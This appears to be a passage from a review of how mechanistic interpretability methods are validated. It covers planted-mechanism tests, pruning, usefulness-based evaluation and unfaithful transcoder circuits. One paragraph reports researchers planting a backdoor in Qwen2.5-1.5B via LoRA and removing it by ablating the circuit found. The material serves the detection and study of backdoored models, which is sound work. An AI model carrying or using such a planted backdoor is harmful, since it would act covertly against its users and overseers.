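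This is a fairer test of learned structure than artificial activations, but it may favour the transcoder, which has nearly the same form as the sparse MLP it imitates. The transcoder kept its lead when Korznikov and colleagues changed how many latents could be active and how it selected them, so an exact match doesn't fully explain the result. An ordinary dense MLP would still be harder for it to imitate. The test also assumes that single neurons are the right units, which their high interpretability supports but doesn't prove.

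Making a finished network sparse has a different effect from training it to be sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models and found that the remaining weights were more modular, but the circuits were no smaller. In the main comparison, the circuits' share of all nodes was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the original model. Sparse training may therefore produce simpler mechanisms than ordinary training, which would make networks trained this way an easier test than ordinary ones, even though nobody chose their mechanisms.

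### Testing methods by their usefulness

Researchers can also judge methods by what they help people do with natural models, such as predicting mistakes or removing an unwanted behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic interpretability" and contrast it with an "ambitious" kind that aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

The case for testing usefulness is strong. The tests can run on the models people care about, without artefacts from planting. They don't require a single true graph, because any explanation that helps with the task counts. They also allow a direct comparison with methods that take less work, such as asking the model to explain itself.

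Predicting new failures, such as the long-list failure that Gao and colleagues found, is an especially good test, because a method can't succeed just by fitting the examples it has already seen. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the ability to predict and shape how models turn out is a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding. Somebody could predict a property of new models by fitting a curve to old ones, without knowing what causes the property.

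When a method fails to help, the failure is hard to explain if nobody knows the true mechanism. The method may have missed the mechanism, the task may not depend on it, or the people using the explanation may have misunderstood the explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues knew the planted rule, so they could check whether a tool had at least pointed to the right fields, which let them tell some of these possibilities apart.

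A method can also be useful without locating anything. Masiak and colleagues planted their backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B with both ordinary LoRA and their sparse version. When they adapted every layer with ordinary LoRA, removing the circuit they found stopped the backdoor and left the model's ability to follow instructions intact. But that circuit typically contained 58% of the added units, and removing a random set of the same size usually stopped the backdoor too. With the sparse version, the circuit contained about 10% of the units, and removing a random set of that size usually left the backdoor working.

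Tests of usefulness can also miss errors in the steps of an explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write directly to several later layers. In a small network with known logic gates, the transcoder replaced long chains of steps with sums of short, direct connections, so its explanations matched the network's behaviour but not its mechanism.

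For example, suppose a network computes b as the opposite of a, then c as the opposite of b. An explanation in which c is copied directly from a always predicts the right output, so it would pass any test based on ordinary inputs. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to change the model by editing b, because it implies that the edit would do nothing, when it would reverse c.
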